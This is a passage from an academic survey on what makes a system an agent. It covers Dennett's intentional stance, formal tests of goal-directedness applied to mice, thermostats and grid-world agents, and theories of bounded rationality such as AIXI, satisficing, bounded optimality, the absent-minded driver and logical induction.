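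A definition of agency would have to limit which frames are allowed, because otherwise everything is an agent in some frame. Abel and colleagues suggest we might choose frames for their predictive or explanatory power, as Dennett would. That seems sensible, but then the choice of frame is no longer arbitrary.

### Who ascribes agency to the observer?

A realist may object that ascribing agency is something an agent does, so it leads to the same regress that Barandiaran and colleagues found for boundaries drawn by observers. If the observer is an agent only because someone else ascribes agency to her, that person needs an observer too. She can't end the regress by ascribing agency to herself, since she would already have to be an agent to do so.

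This is a good objection to the view that something is an agent because it is treated as one. Dennett can avoid it because he doesn't hold that view. For him, a system is an agent if the intentional stance *would* predict it well. The pattern that makes this possible exists whether or not anyone notices it, so the first creature with beliefs and desires didn't need another creature to interpret it.

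He also thinks observers can't avoid taking the stance towards themselves. His Martians might fail to see us as agents, but if they observe, make predictions and communicate, they must see themselves as agents. Even if this shows that they can't do without the idea of agency, it doesn't show that they are agents.

Dennett's reply to the regress is convincing, but it makes the lectern harder to exclude. The reply relies on patterns that exist without any observer, and the lectern's behaviour has such a pattern. He excludes the lectern by considering what the intentional stance adds to an observer's other ways of predicting, which varies between observers. His point about the stockbroker best combines the two arguments. Many different movements would have placed her order, and that is true whoever is watching, whereas the lectern has no alternative ways of staying where it is.

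## Tests for whether a system is an agent

Dennett's theory makes a system's agency depend on how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, but he gives no procedure for measuring this. Other researchers have proposed tests that measure it. Tests that rely less on the observer's expectations require more access to the system. The first test below needs only a record of behaviour, and the last needs a complete wiring diagram.

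### Device or agent?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of what a system does. If it is a device, it follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. If it is an agent, it picks outputs that serve a goal. The observer supplies the boundary, a model of the environment, and a weighted list of possible rules and goals. If she thinks at the start that "device" and "agent" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

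$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over the rules.

In an example with invented numbers, a robotic vacuum cleaner makes ten left-or-right choices, each taking it closer to its charging station. The observer considers four equally likely goals and assumes that an agent makes the better choice 90% of the time. If the goal is the station, the probability of these ten choices is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If the other goals make them very improbable, $M_g$ is about 0.35/4 = 0.087. She also considers 1,000 equally likely rules, five of which produce exactly this path, so $M_d$ is 0.005. For her, the probability that the robot is an agent is about 0.95. An engineer who knows such machines considers only five rules, one of which fits. For him, $M_d$ is 0.2, and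 the probability that the robot is an agent is only 0.30.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible rules, about $10^{14}$ of them, chose each move from the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The probabilities they report imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
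|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | device | about 12 to 1 |

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned back towards the green one. The agent explanation did much better than the alternative if the observer allowed for agents that change their goals, and much worse if she didn't.

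The observer might try to avoid such choices by including every computable rule, weighted by simplicity as in AIXI. But one of those rules is a program that takes any goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. She can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by adding a program of fixed length, which limits the evidence for agency however long she watches. If she also penalises rules that take a long time to compute, everything may look like an agent, because the penalty counts planning time for devices but not for agents. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising complex goals more heavily, but the behaviour doesn't determine how much heavier the penalty should be.

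### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the list of rules and ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. The observer names a utility function and considers agents of every level of competence $\beta$, from random to perfect. For a single decision with $n$ options, the score is

$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta\,EU(a)}.$$

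Suppose a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success.

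If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can search for the utility function with the highest score, but she has to choose which variables that function may depend on. She must leave out the system's own actions, because every deterministic system is perfectly directed at doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues gave a simulated walker a target area of one to four squares. The walker's score for the official goal fell as the area grew, since reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the walker always went to the nearest target squares.

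Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes, so we can't tell a mouse that wants to fall in from one that wanders at random. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues claim only to measure the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and here there is none. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that goals can differ in ways that behaviour doesn't reveal, as when one tennis player wants to win and another wants to win in under two hours. And if two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which soon makes the calculation intractable.

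These objections show that a score always depends on the goal the observer names. Two observers who name the same goal, variables and environment will still calculate the same number, so the score isn't a matter of opinion.

Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a method by Everitt and colleagues that separates willingness from ability. It first measures an agent's abilities in controlled tasks, then compares the agent's behaviour with the best those abilities allow. A mouse that often gets lost because it has a poor sense of smell would then not seem indifferent to cheese.

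### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It may seem to have the goal of stopping the water if we only watch it, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

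To test whether a system is an agent, an experimenter has to change a variable's mechanism, which is Kenton and colleagues' term for how that variable depends on others. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse should choose right.

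Moving the mouse by hand once would change its position but not the mechanism. The experimenter instead changes the set-up for a long series of trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change:

1. She alters the ice so that the mouse usually slides to the side it didn't choose. Choosing left now gets the cheese with probability 0.7, and the mouse switches to left. It also switches if she leaves the ice alone and usually puts the cheese on the left.
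2. She hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is. Changes to the ice no longer affect what the mouse chooses, so its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.
3. She carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese no longer affects its choice, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its choice brought about.

She concludes that the mouse's choice is a decision and that the mouse aims to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm labels every variable correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and never switch policy without a reason. If two agents, such as a person and a robot assistant, share one utility function, the algorithm counts them as a single agent.

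The observer still has to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues take a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

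If we leave the blueprint out of the model, the thermometer is classified as a decision. The experiments detect that the designer would have made a different thermometer for a different temperature scale, and the choice of variables affects only where her adaptation shows up in the model. But someone who took "decision" to mean "agent" would conclude that the thermometer was an agent.

This test also counts some bacteria as agents and not others. If bacteria could no longer digest a sugar, one whose metabolism guides its swimming would eventually stop swimming toward it, while one whose receptor controls its flagella directly would continue. Barandiaran and colleagues make the same distinction, but base it on self-maintenance.

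### Reading beliefs from internal states

The tests so far treat the system as a closed box, as do the readings of behaviour that McGregor and colleagues study. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, open the box. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which rewards depend on a state of the world that the agent can't see directly. The observer supplies such a problem and a full description of a machine, including its internal states, how inputs change them, and the output that each state produces. She then looks for a way to assign a belief to every internal state that meets two conditions:

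- When an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- The machine's output in each state is the best action given the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist with an example based on a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the world is in condition 1 and not condition 2. Suppose the number is 0.5. Given the action the machine then takes, the world's next condition is 1 with probability 0.45. The machine receives input "1" with probability 0.9 in condition 1 and 0.4 in condition 2. If it receives this input, the new probability of condition 1 should be

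$$\frac{0.45\times 0.9}{0.45\times 0.9+0.55\times 0.4}=0.648,$$

and the rule that governs the machine does move it from 0.5 to 0.648. Its beliefs need only be consistent, not correct, so the real world may be nothing like the one in the problem.

Any machine that contains no randomness can meet the conditions, because the observer can tailor a problem to it, as with McGregor and colleagues' imagined worlds. She makes the hidden state always match the machine's internal state and rewards only the output that the machine produces in each state. She therefore still has to decide which problems are worth considering. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the problem *together* an agent, which at least makes her choice explicit.

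Xu and Rivera train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a neural network's internal activity, so they don't need to specify a decision problem. But the classifier needs labelled examples, and to label them they assume that networks trained with sparse feedback are the goal-directed ones.

### Actions caused from within

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, ask which parts of a system cause its actions, without assigning it any beliefs or goals. They evolved simulated creatures, called animats, that move left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. An animat's brain has at most eight on-off units, of which two are sensors, two are motors and four are hidden units in between. There were three versions of the task:

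- In the baseline version, animats with two sensors had to catch blocks of width 1 and avoid blocks of width 3.
- In the one-sensor version, they had the same task with only one sensor.
- In the hard version, they had two sensors and had to catch widths 1 and 4 and avoid widths 2 and 3.

For each version, Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations. They then looked for the cause of each motor state among the sensors and hidden units one step earlier. In one case, a motor was off because one sensor and one hidden unit had both been on. The strength of this cause was 1.415 bits, so learning that the motor was off makes that combination about 2.7 times as probable. They also traced the causes of those causes, going back as many as 15 steps.

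The chains of causes were stronger, longer and more complex in the hard version and among the successful one-sensor animats than in the baseline, which requires less memory. But the share of the causes that lay in hidden units was higher only for the one-sensor animats. Those facing the hard task relied more on both their sensors and their hidden units. The same animat could also make the same move at different times from different causes, which a description of its general behaviour would miss.

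The study measures how far an animat's actions came from inside it. This doesn't show whether the animat is an agent, since a wound-up clock also moves its hands from within. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose in advance which units made up each animat. They also mention a stricter definition, citing Larissa Albantakis's *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017). Under that definition, an agent must have stable causal borders that it defines and maintains itself, and its actions must originate within them.

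They suggest finding such borders with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who co-wrote the study. The theory measures how much a set of parts, taken as a whole, constrains its own past and future beyond what the parts do separately. A set whose parts constrain one another strongly stands out from its surroundings. The observer must supply the basic units, the length of a time step, and the probability of every transition, but doesn't have to propose a goal or say where the agent ends. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) similarly holds that agency requires a quantitative account of causation that doesn't reduce everything to the smallest parts.

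### Searle's wall and Block's table

Two philosophical arguments support looking for agency inside the system. John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), separates features that things have whatever anyone thinks, such as mass, from features that exist only relative to observers, such as being money. Calling a dry lawn thirsty only describes it *as if* it wanted water, whereas a thirsty person wants water even if nobody finds it useful to describe her that way. Searle concludes that having a desire can't consist in being usefully described as having one. He thinks computation, like money, is observer-relative. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the steps of a word-processing program, so if a match were enough, the wall would be running the program.

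Critics reply that the wall matches only one run of the program. If the user had pressed a different key, the program would have taken different steps, but nothing would have made the wall's molecules change to match. Biehl and Virgo's conditions cover every input that the interpretation allows, so matching one run does not satisfy them. The thirsty person is a better argument for Searle, but Dennett's answer to the regress of observers also applies here, because the description would predict her behavior well even if nobody used it.

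Ned Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is harder to answer. He imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every sensible conversation of a certain length. It talks like an intelligent person, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster. A similar table for agency could list what Kenton and colleagues' mouse would do after every possible history of trials, including those in which someone alters the ice or moves the cheese.

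This table passes every test that the mouse passes, except perhaps the search for causal borders, which depends on how a system's parts affect one another. The table behaves as the mouse does, so Orseau and colleagues' odds and MacDermott and colleagues' score are the same for both. It also adapts to altered ice as the mouse does, because it includes histories in which the ice is altered. If we can read the mouse's internal states as beliefs, we can assign the same beliefs to the matching places in the table.

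One reply is that Block's lookup table could not exist. A controller that received one of ten readings every minute would need $10^{60}$ entries for the sixtieth minute alone. Block answers that his argument concerns what intelligence *is*, not what we could build. Others reply that the intelligence belongs to whoever filled in the table, and Block agrees. If he is right, passing a behavioural test doesn't make something an agent. Passing can still be good evidence of agency, because any system small enough to exist must produce such varied behaviour by some method more compact than a lookup table.

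### Five verdicts on a thermostat

| Test | Verdict on the thermostat |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Undecided. "Heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The maximum score. If cold and warm readings are equally common and it always switches correctly, it scores 0.69, like the perfect mouse. |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent when taken together with the process that designed it. |
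| Biehl and Virgo | An agent when paired with a suitable problem, such as keeping warm in a house where the readings are accurate. |
| Causal borders | Probably not an agent. Its sensor causes what it does, and it doesn't maintain any border. |

MacDermott and colleagues rate the thermostat higher than Orseau and colleagues do because they compare the goal's predictions of its behavior with chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare them with those of a simple rule. Kenton and colleagues disagree with both because they consider a hypothetical house where the heater cools the room. The existing thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever that room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so including the design process changes the verdict. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by reward, which would change their policies only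 if someone retrained them.

Someone could run this experiment and give the other observers the results. Suppose Orseau and colleagues' observer expects an agent to make the better choice 90% of the time, and a device to follow its rule 90% of the time. If the thermostat switches on the cooling "heater" at a cold reading, that reading favours the device by 9 to 1. Three such readings favour it by 729 to 1. MacDermott and colleagues' score would still be 0.69, because the thermostat would now be wrong every time. They mention a version of the measure that makes the score negative in such cases, but it still treats the thermostat as strongly directed at the temperature, though in the wrong direction.

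## Ideal agents and agents with limited computation

A system may fail a test of agency because it has no goals, or because it has too little time, memory or computing power to pursue its goals well. Theories of ideal agents ignore these limits.

Theories of ideal agents assume that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues point out that a person may believe there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49. Their own theory cannot represent such a person, because the two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances. Ideal agents also need no time to think. A real chess program designed to find the right move may take $10^{50}$ times too long, according to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Finally, an ideal agent has a hypothesis for every environment it might be in. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy could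 not store that many hypotheses.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To weigh its hypotheses, AIXI has to determine which programs reproduce everything it has experienced. Suppose a program has reproduced half of AIXI's observations and then run for a billion steps without producing the next one. It may produce that observation one step later or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which. A computer can run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight to a total when it reproduces the data. The total rises towards the right value, but we can't tell how close it is.

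*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI with an infinite future, as Hutter first defined it, is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can make successive guesses about AIXI's next action that always eventually settle on the right one. AIXI's incomputability would matter less if a program could do this.

The computer may never settle on one of two actions that have exactly the same value, because its estimates for them approach the same number and which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. Either action would do, but the computer can't establish that they are tied. The original definition also counts only futures in which the environment never stops responding, and no finite calculation can confirm that something will never stop.

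Leike and Hutter avoid both difficulties by letting the agent choose any action within a small margin of the best and by redefining the value of a policy so that it doesn't depend on surviving forever. This version is limit computable. They think any ideal must be limit computable, because one we couldn't approach would be useless for guiding research.

### What an unreachable ideal is for

Genewein and colleagues defend AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence. Such a limit is useful because future AI systems may be very different from the ones we can extrapolate from today. For prediction, the theory also shows that an ideal learner loses little by starting without knowledge of its environment. If a predictor that knows the true environment makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E$ plus a constant times $\sqrt{E}$. When $E$ is 10,000, that is at most 100 times the constant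 in extra errors.

Genewein and colleagues concede that practical algorithms are hard to derive from AIXI. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. Researchers have still used AIXI as a template. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models, and samples possible futures at random instead of examining every one.

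The upper limit is not fully objective, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI with a dogmatic prior never recovers from such a choice, whereas a pure predictor does as it receives more data.

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. This is because, for any policy, some environment gives it high reward and gives other policies low reward. AIXI is therefore the best agent only relative to a weighting of environments, and its defenders have to argue for that weighting.

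### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon wanted a theory that begins with the limits. His satisficing agent examines options until it finds one that meets a preset aspiration level, and then stops. Suppose the bakery is looking for premises. Their values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each viewing costs 2. The bakery takes the first premises that meet its level:

| Aspiration level | Average number of viewings | Average value of the premises | Average result after costs |
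|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best level is 80. At that level, another viewing has a one-in-five chance of an improvement averaging 10, so its expected gain is 2, which is exactly what it costs. But to work this out, the bakery would have to know how the values are spread. Simon's agent adjusts its aspirations without knowing this, raising them when good options are easy to find and lowering them when they are not.

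*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* accepts that satisficing describes many real agents and policies, but denies that it is a general account of how a limited agent ought to work. Researchers calculated optimal aspiration levels for some problems, but did not ask whether an agent with a different design, such as one that compares several premises before choosing, would do better.

### The best program for a given machine

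Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, who wrote that paper, propose to compare whole programs. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} U\big(\mathit{effects}(\mathit{Agent}(l,M),E)\big).$$

$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathit{Agent}(l,M)$ is the policy that results when it runs program $l$. As before, $\mathit{effects}$ gives the history that this policy produces in environment $E$, and $U$ scores that history. The policy includes the delays, because the machine takes no action while it is computing.

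Russell and Subramanian apply the idea to a mail-sorting machine. Suppose a letter arrives every second, and the machine has to choose a bin before the next one comes. One program takes half a second and reads 80% of addresses correctly. Another reads 99% correctly but takes two seconds, so it never finishes in time. If these are the only programs, the first is bounded optimal despite its errors, because no other program does better on this machine. The second would be bounded optimal on a machine four times as fast.

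The essay *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* objects that the best program for one computer may not run on another. A theory of best programs might then explain little about agents in general.

Russell and Subramanian partly answer this objection by requiring only that a program do as well as any other when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. Suppose the sorter doesn't know when it will have to choose. It can run a routine designed for one second, then one for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and keep the latest result. If someone interrupts it just before 15 seconds, it has finished the one-, two- and four-second routines. At any time after the first second, the last routine it finished took more than a quarter of the time elapsed. A machine four times as fast would therefore make up for not knowing the deadline. Allowing for a constant factor makes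 the theory less sensitive to a machine's speed, but the objection still holds for machines that differ in other ways.

### The absent-minded driver

Limited memory can change what kind of program is best. The forgetful driver who had to take the second of two identical exits comes from a problem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997). In the original, the driver gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

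If she always leaves, she gets 0, and if she always continues, she gets 1. If she continues with probability $p$ at each exit, her expected payoff is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2.$$

This is highest when $4-6p=0$, so she should continue with probability 2/3. Her expected payoff is then 4/3.

An agent with perfect memory never needs to randomise. If the driver tossed a single coin before leaving home and followed the result at both exits, she would get only an average of 0 and 1. She does better by randomising separately at each exit, because she may then continue at the first and leave at the second, which no fixed choice allows.

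The problem also raises a puzzle about sticking to plans. If she can't randomise, she plans to continue, which gives her a payoff of 1. But when she reaches an exit, she may reason that it is equally likely to be either one, so leaving has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Leaving now seems better than following her plan, although she has learned nothing she did not expect.

The random plan avoids this problem, at least if she takes her behaviour at the other exit as fixed, as Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry proposed. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the probability that she is at the first is 3/5.

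- Leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 1 at the second exit. At the first it is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because she will randomise again at the second. On average that is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so she has no reason to abandon the plan.

McGregor and colleagues' rule for updating ascribed beliefs fails for such a driver but works for some limited agents. It works if the agent could switch from any policy it can follow to any other after a particular history. The driver can't do this because she doesn't know which history she has had.

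A bacterium also has little memory, so its random tumbling might be the best policy available to it.

### Paying for information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) put a price on deliberation. Their agent begins with a habit, $p_0(a)$, which is the probability that it would take each action without thinking. Deliberation changes these probabilities to $p(a)$, and the agent pays for the change. It chooses $p$ to maximise

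$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures the information needed to move from the habit to the new probabilities, and $1/\beta$ is the penalty per unit of information. The formula has the same form as free energy in physics, although the penalty here is for information.

To find the best $p$, we add a term $\lambda\big(1-\sum_a p(a)\big)$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $p(a)$ to zero:

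$$U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}+1\right)-\lambda=0.$$

So $\ln\big(p(a)/p_0(a)\big)$ equals $\beta U(a)$ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Therefore

$$p(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

Suppose the bakery is choosing between two flour suppliers, with utilities of 3 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1. If it has no habit either way, it picks the better supplier with probability $e^3/(e^3+e)$, or about 0.88. Its expected utility is 2.76, and subtracting 0.33 for processing information leaves 2.43. Always picking the better supplier would give a utility of 3, but subtracting 0.69 for processing would leave 2.31. If the bakery didn't think at all, it would get 2.

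If the bakery habitually picks the worse supplier 90% of the time, it picks the better one only about 45% of the time after deliberating. As $\beta$ increases, the penalty for processing information shrinks and the agent approaches an expected utility maximiser. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the agent follows its habit.

This model explains why limited agents make more mistakes when the stakes are low. It is less convincing as a measure of how much computation a choice requires. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is even. If the agent starts undecided, the model counts at most one bit of information, whether the agent looks the answer up or spends a month calculating it. The second sum measures how far the agent moves from its habit, which may have little to do with how much it had to compute.

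### Betting on unproved mathematics

An agent that hasn't worked out the trillionth digit of π is uncertain about something that already follows from what it knows. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues describe a reasoner that improves its probabilities for mathematical claims over time. They treat the probability of a claim as the price, in an imaginary market, of a share that pays 1 if the claim is true.

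A trader is a method for buying and selling shares that runs fast enough, meaning in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the number of days so far. Let $N_n(w)$ be the value of its cash and shares on day $n$ if the open questions turn out as in $w$. Here $w$ may be any set of answers that the proofs found by day $n$ don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if

$$\inf_{n,w}N_n(w)>-\infty\quad\text{and}\quad\sup_{n,w}N_n(w)=\infty.$$

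A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

If the market keeps pricing a claim and its negation at 0.4 each, a trader can buy both for 0.8 every day, and one of them must pay 1. The trader's profit would grow without limit, so prices that meet the criterion can't stay at 0.4 each.

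The criterion also leads to sensible guesses. Suppose the market keeps setting a price of 0.3 on claims that some remote digit of π is a 7, and each claim is too hard to check in time. If sevens turn up a tenth of the time, with no pattern that a fast method could detect, a trader who sells these shares gains 0.2 per share on average. The trader can limit its losses by starting with small bets. The criterion therefore requires the price to approach 0.1.

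Garrabrant and his colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it simulates more traders, limits how much they can lose, and finds prices at which none of them can gain much. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run, so its prices on any particular day may be inconsistent. *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* treats logical induction as a bounded approximation of Solomonoff's method. The essay argues that logical induction probably won't help us understand real systems, because it is hard to see how to train a logical inductor by small continuous adjustments, as engineers train modern AI systems.

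Logical induction provides beliefs, but an agent also has to act. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extend the idea to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives one. It also considers hypotheses, which are fast methods that recommend an option and promise a reward. A bounded inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

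- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate and the agent keeps rejecting it, the agent must have tested it again and again. In those tests, the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

This applies to Emmy's choice between five and ten dollars if she faces it repeatedly. Suppose she always takes the five and expects five, while one hypothesis recommends the ten and promises ten. She has to test that hypothesis, and every test pays the promised ten dollars, so she can't keep rejecting it. In the original problem, her false belief about the ten kept her from ever testing that belief.

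Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction, similar to the one Ngo proposes for sub-agents. The agents learn to value a bet on remote digits of π at its average payoff, and can play games against one another without the imaginary oracle that Leike and colleagues needed. The theory suits agents that can recover from their mistakes, because an agent that has to test every promising hypothesis will eventually test a dangerous one.

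### Is a bounded agent an ideal agent with a smaller problem?

Most of these theories still involve maximising something. The best aspiration level, the best program, and Ortega and Braun's choice rule are all solutions to ordinary optimisation problems. A defender of the ideal agent can say that these theories only add a penalty for thinking to the utility function and remove the options the agent can't manage.

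This is largely right about the absent-minded driver. An ideal adviser choosing a policy for her would tell her to continue with probability 2/3, but the ideal agent here is the adviser. The driver has to randomise, and her beliefs don't update as an ideal agent's would, so a theory of ideal agents would describe her badly.

Limits can also change how agents behave towards one another. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. Unlimited players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The only equilibrium is to defect in every round. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* cites a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially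 cooperative equilibrium exists. In the simplest case, the machines have too few states to count the rounds, so they can't save their defection for the last one.

The distance from the ideal is also not enough to describe a limited agent. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare two chess players. One looks up each position in a table of past games, and the other calculates ahead. They might play equally well today, but more memory would help only the player that uses the table, and more thinking time would help only the one that calculates.

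Logical uncertainty is the hardest case for the defender. Reducing the number of options doesn't help, because an ideal agent with only two options still knows the trillionth digit of π. We can't treat the digit as an unknown feature of the environment either, since there is no possible world in which it is different. Garrabrant and his colleagues had to allow temporarily inconsistent probabilities, which changes the theory and not just the problem.

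### Deciding how long to think

If thinking uses limited resources, an agent has to decide how much of it to do, and that decision also takes thought. The bakery's owners could spend a day studying a lease. They could first spend an hour deciding whether the day would be worthwhile, and before that a few minutes deciding whether to spend the hour.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* argues in response that finding the best sequence of thoughts for a decision is often harder than making the decision. Ortega and Braun's rule has the same difficulty if we read it as advice. To calculate the probabilities, the bakery has to know what both suppliers are worth, and if it knows that, it can pick the better one.

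Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging a program over its whole life. The program may use a crude rule for when to stop computing, such as a limit on how many moves ahead a chess program searches, without having to justify the rule each time. The program's designer also has limited time and so faces the same problem. But a best program for the machine can exist even if nobody can find it, so the regress is no objection to bounded optimality as a standard for judging agents. The regress does limit how much the standard can help an agent that is still deciding.

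Unlike thermostats, organisations face this problem because they choose how long to think. They usually stop the regress with a procedure. Russell and Subramanian cite Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. The bakery's owners might agree to decide about the lease by Friday, which could be a good rule even if none of them can show that Thursday would be worse.

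## Does agency depend on its physical substrate?

Limits on time and memory constrain an agent whatever it is made of, but the material, or substrate, may matter too. Almost everyone agrees that every agent needs *some* substrate, because something physical has to do the sensing, remembering and acting. The claim that *only some* substrates will do is far more controversial. If it were true, two systems could be organised in exactly the same way, but only one would be an agent because of what it was made of.

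### The functionalist argument

Functionalists reject the controversial claim. The philosopher Hilary Putnam set out their view in 1967 for mental states such as pain. He proposed that an organism can feel pain if it has the right functional organisation, meaning the right pattern of dependence among its inputs, internal states and outputs. Applied to agency, the argument has two premises:

1. Whether a system is an agent depends only on its organisation.
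2. Different materials can have the organisation that makes something an agent.
3. Therefore an agent need not be made of any particular material.

The second premise is a form of multiple realisability. Putnam used the idea against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he argued that if physically different kinds of thing can realise pain, then pain can't be identical to any one of them.

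In the thermostat, either a metal strip that bends as it cools or a chip with an electronic sensor can close the heating switch. The bakery can move from paper ledgers to computers, and eventually replace all its staff, and carry on trading. The bacterium is a harder case, since nobody has built a working one out of metal or silicon.

Some philosophers doubt that multiple realisation is as common as functionalists assume. The Brains Blog's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* argues that evidence for it is harder to find than most philosophers have thought. One difficulty is deciding how much detail two systems must share to have "the same organisation". The metal strip bends gradually, while the chip might take a reading every second, so a detailed enough description would distinguish them.

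Both premises depend on how much detail "organisation" includes. If it includes only inputs, outputs and the states between them, many materials can share it, but Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that it is enough for agency. If it also includes how a system produces its own parts, they could accept that it is enough, but far fewer materials could share it.

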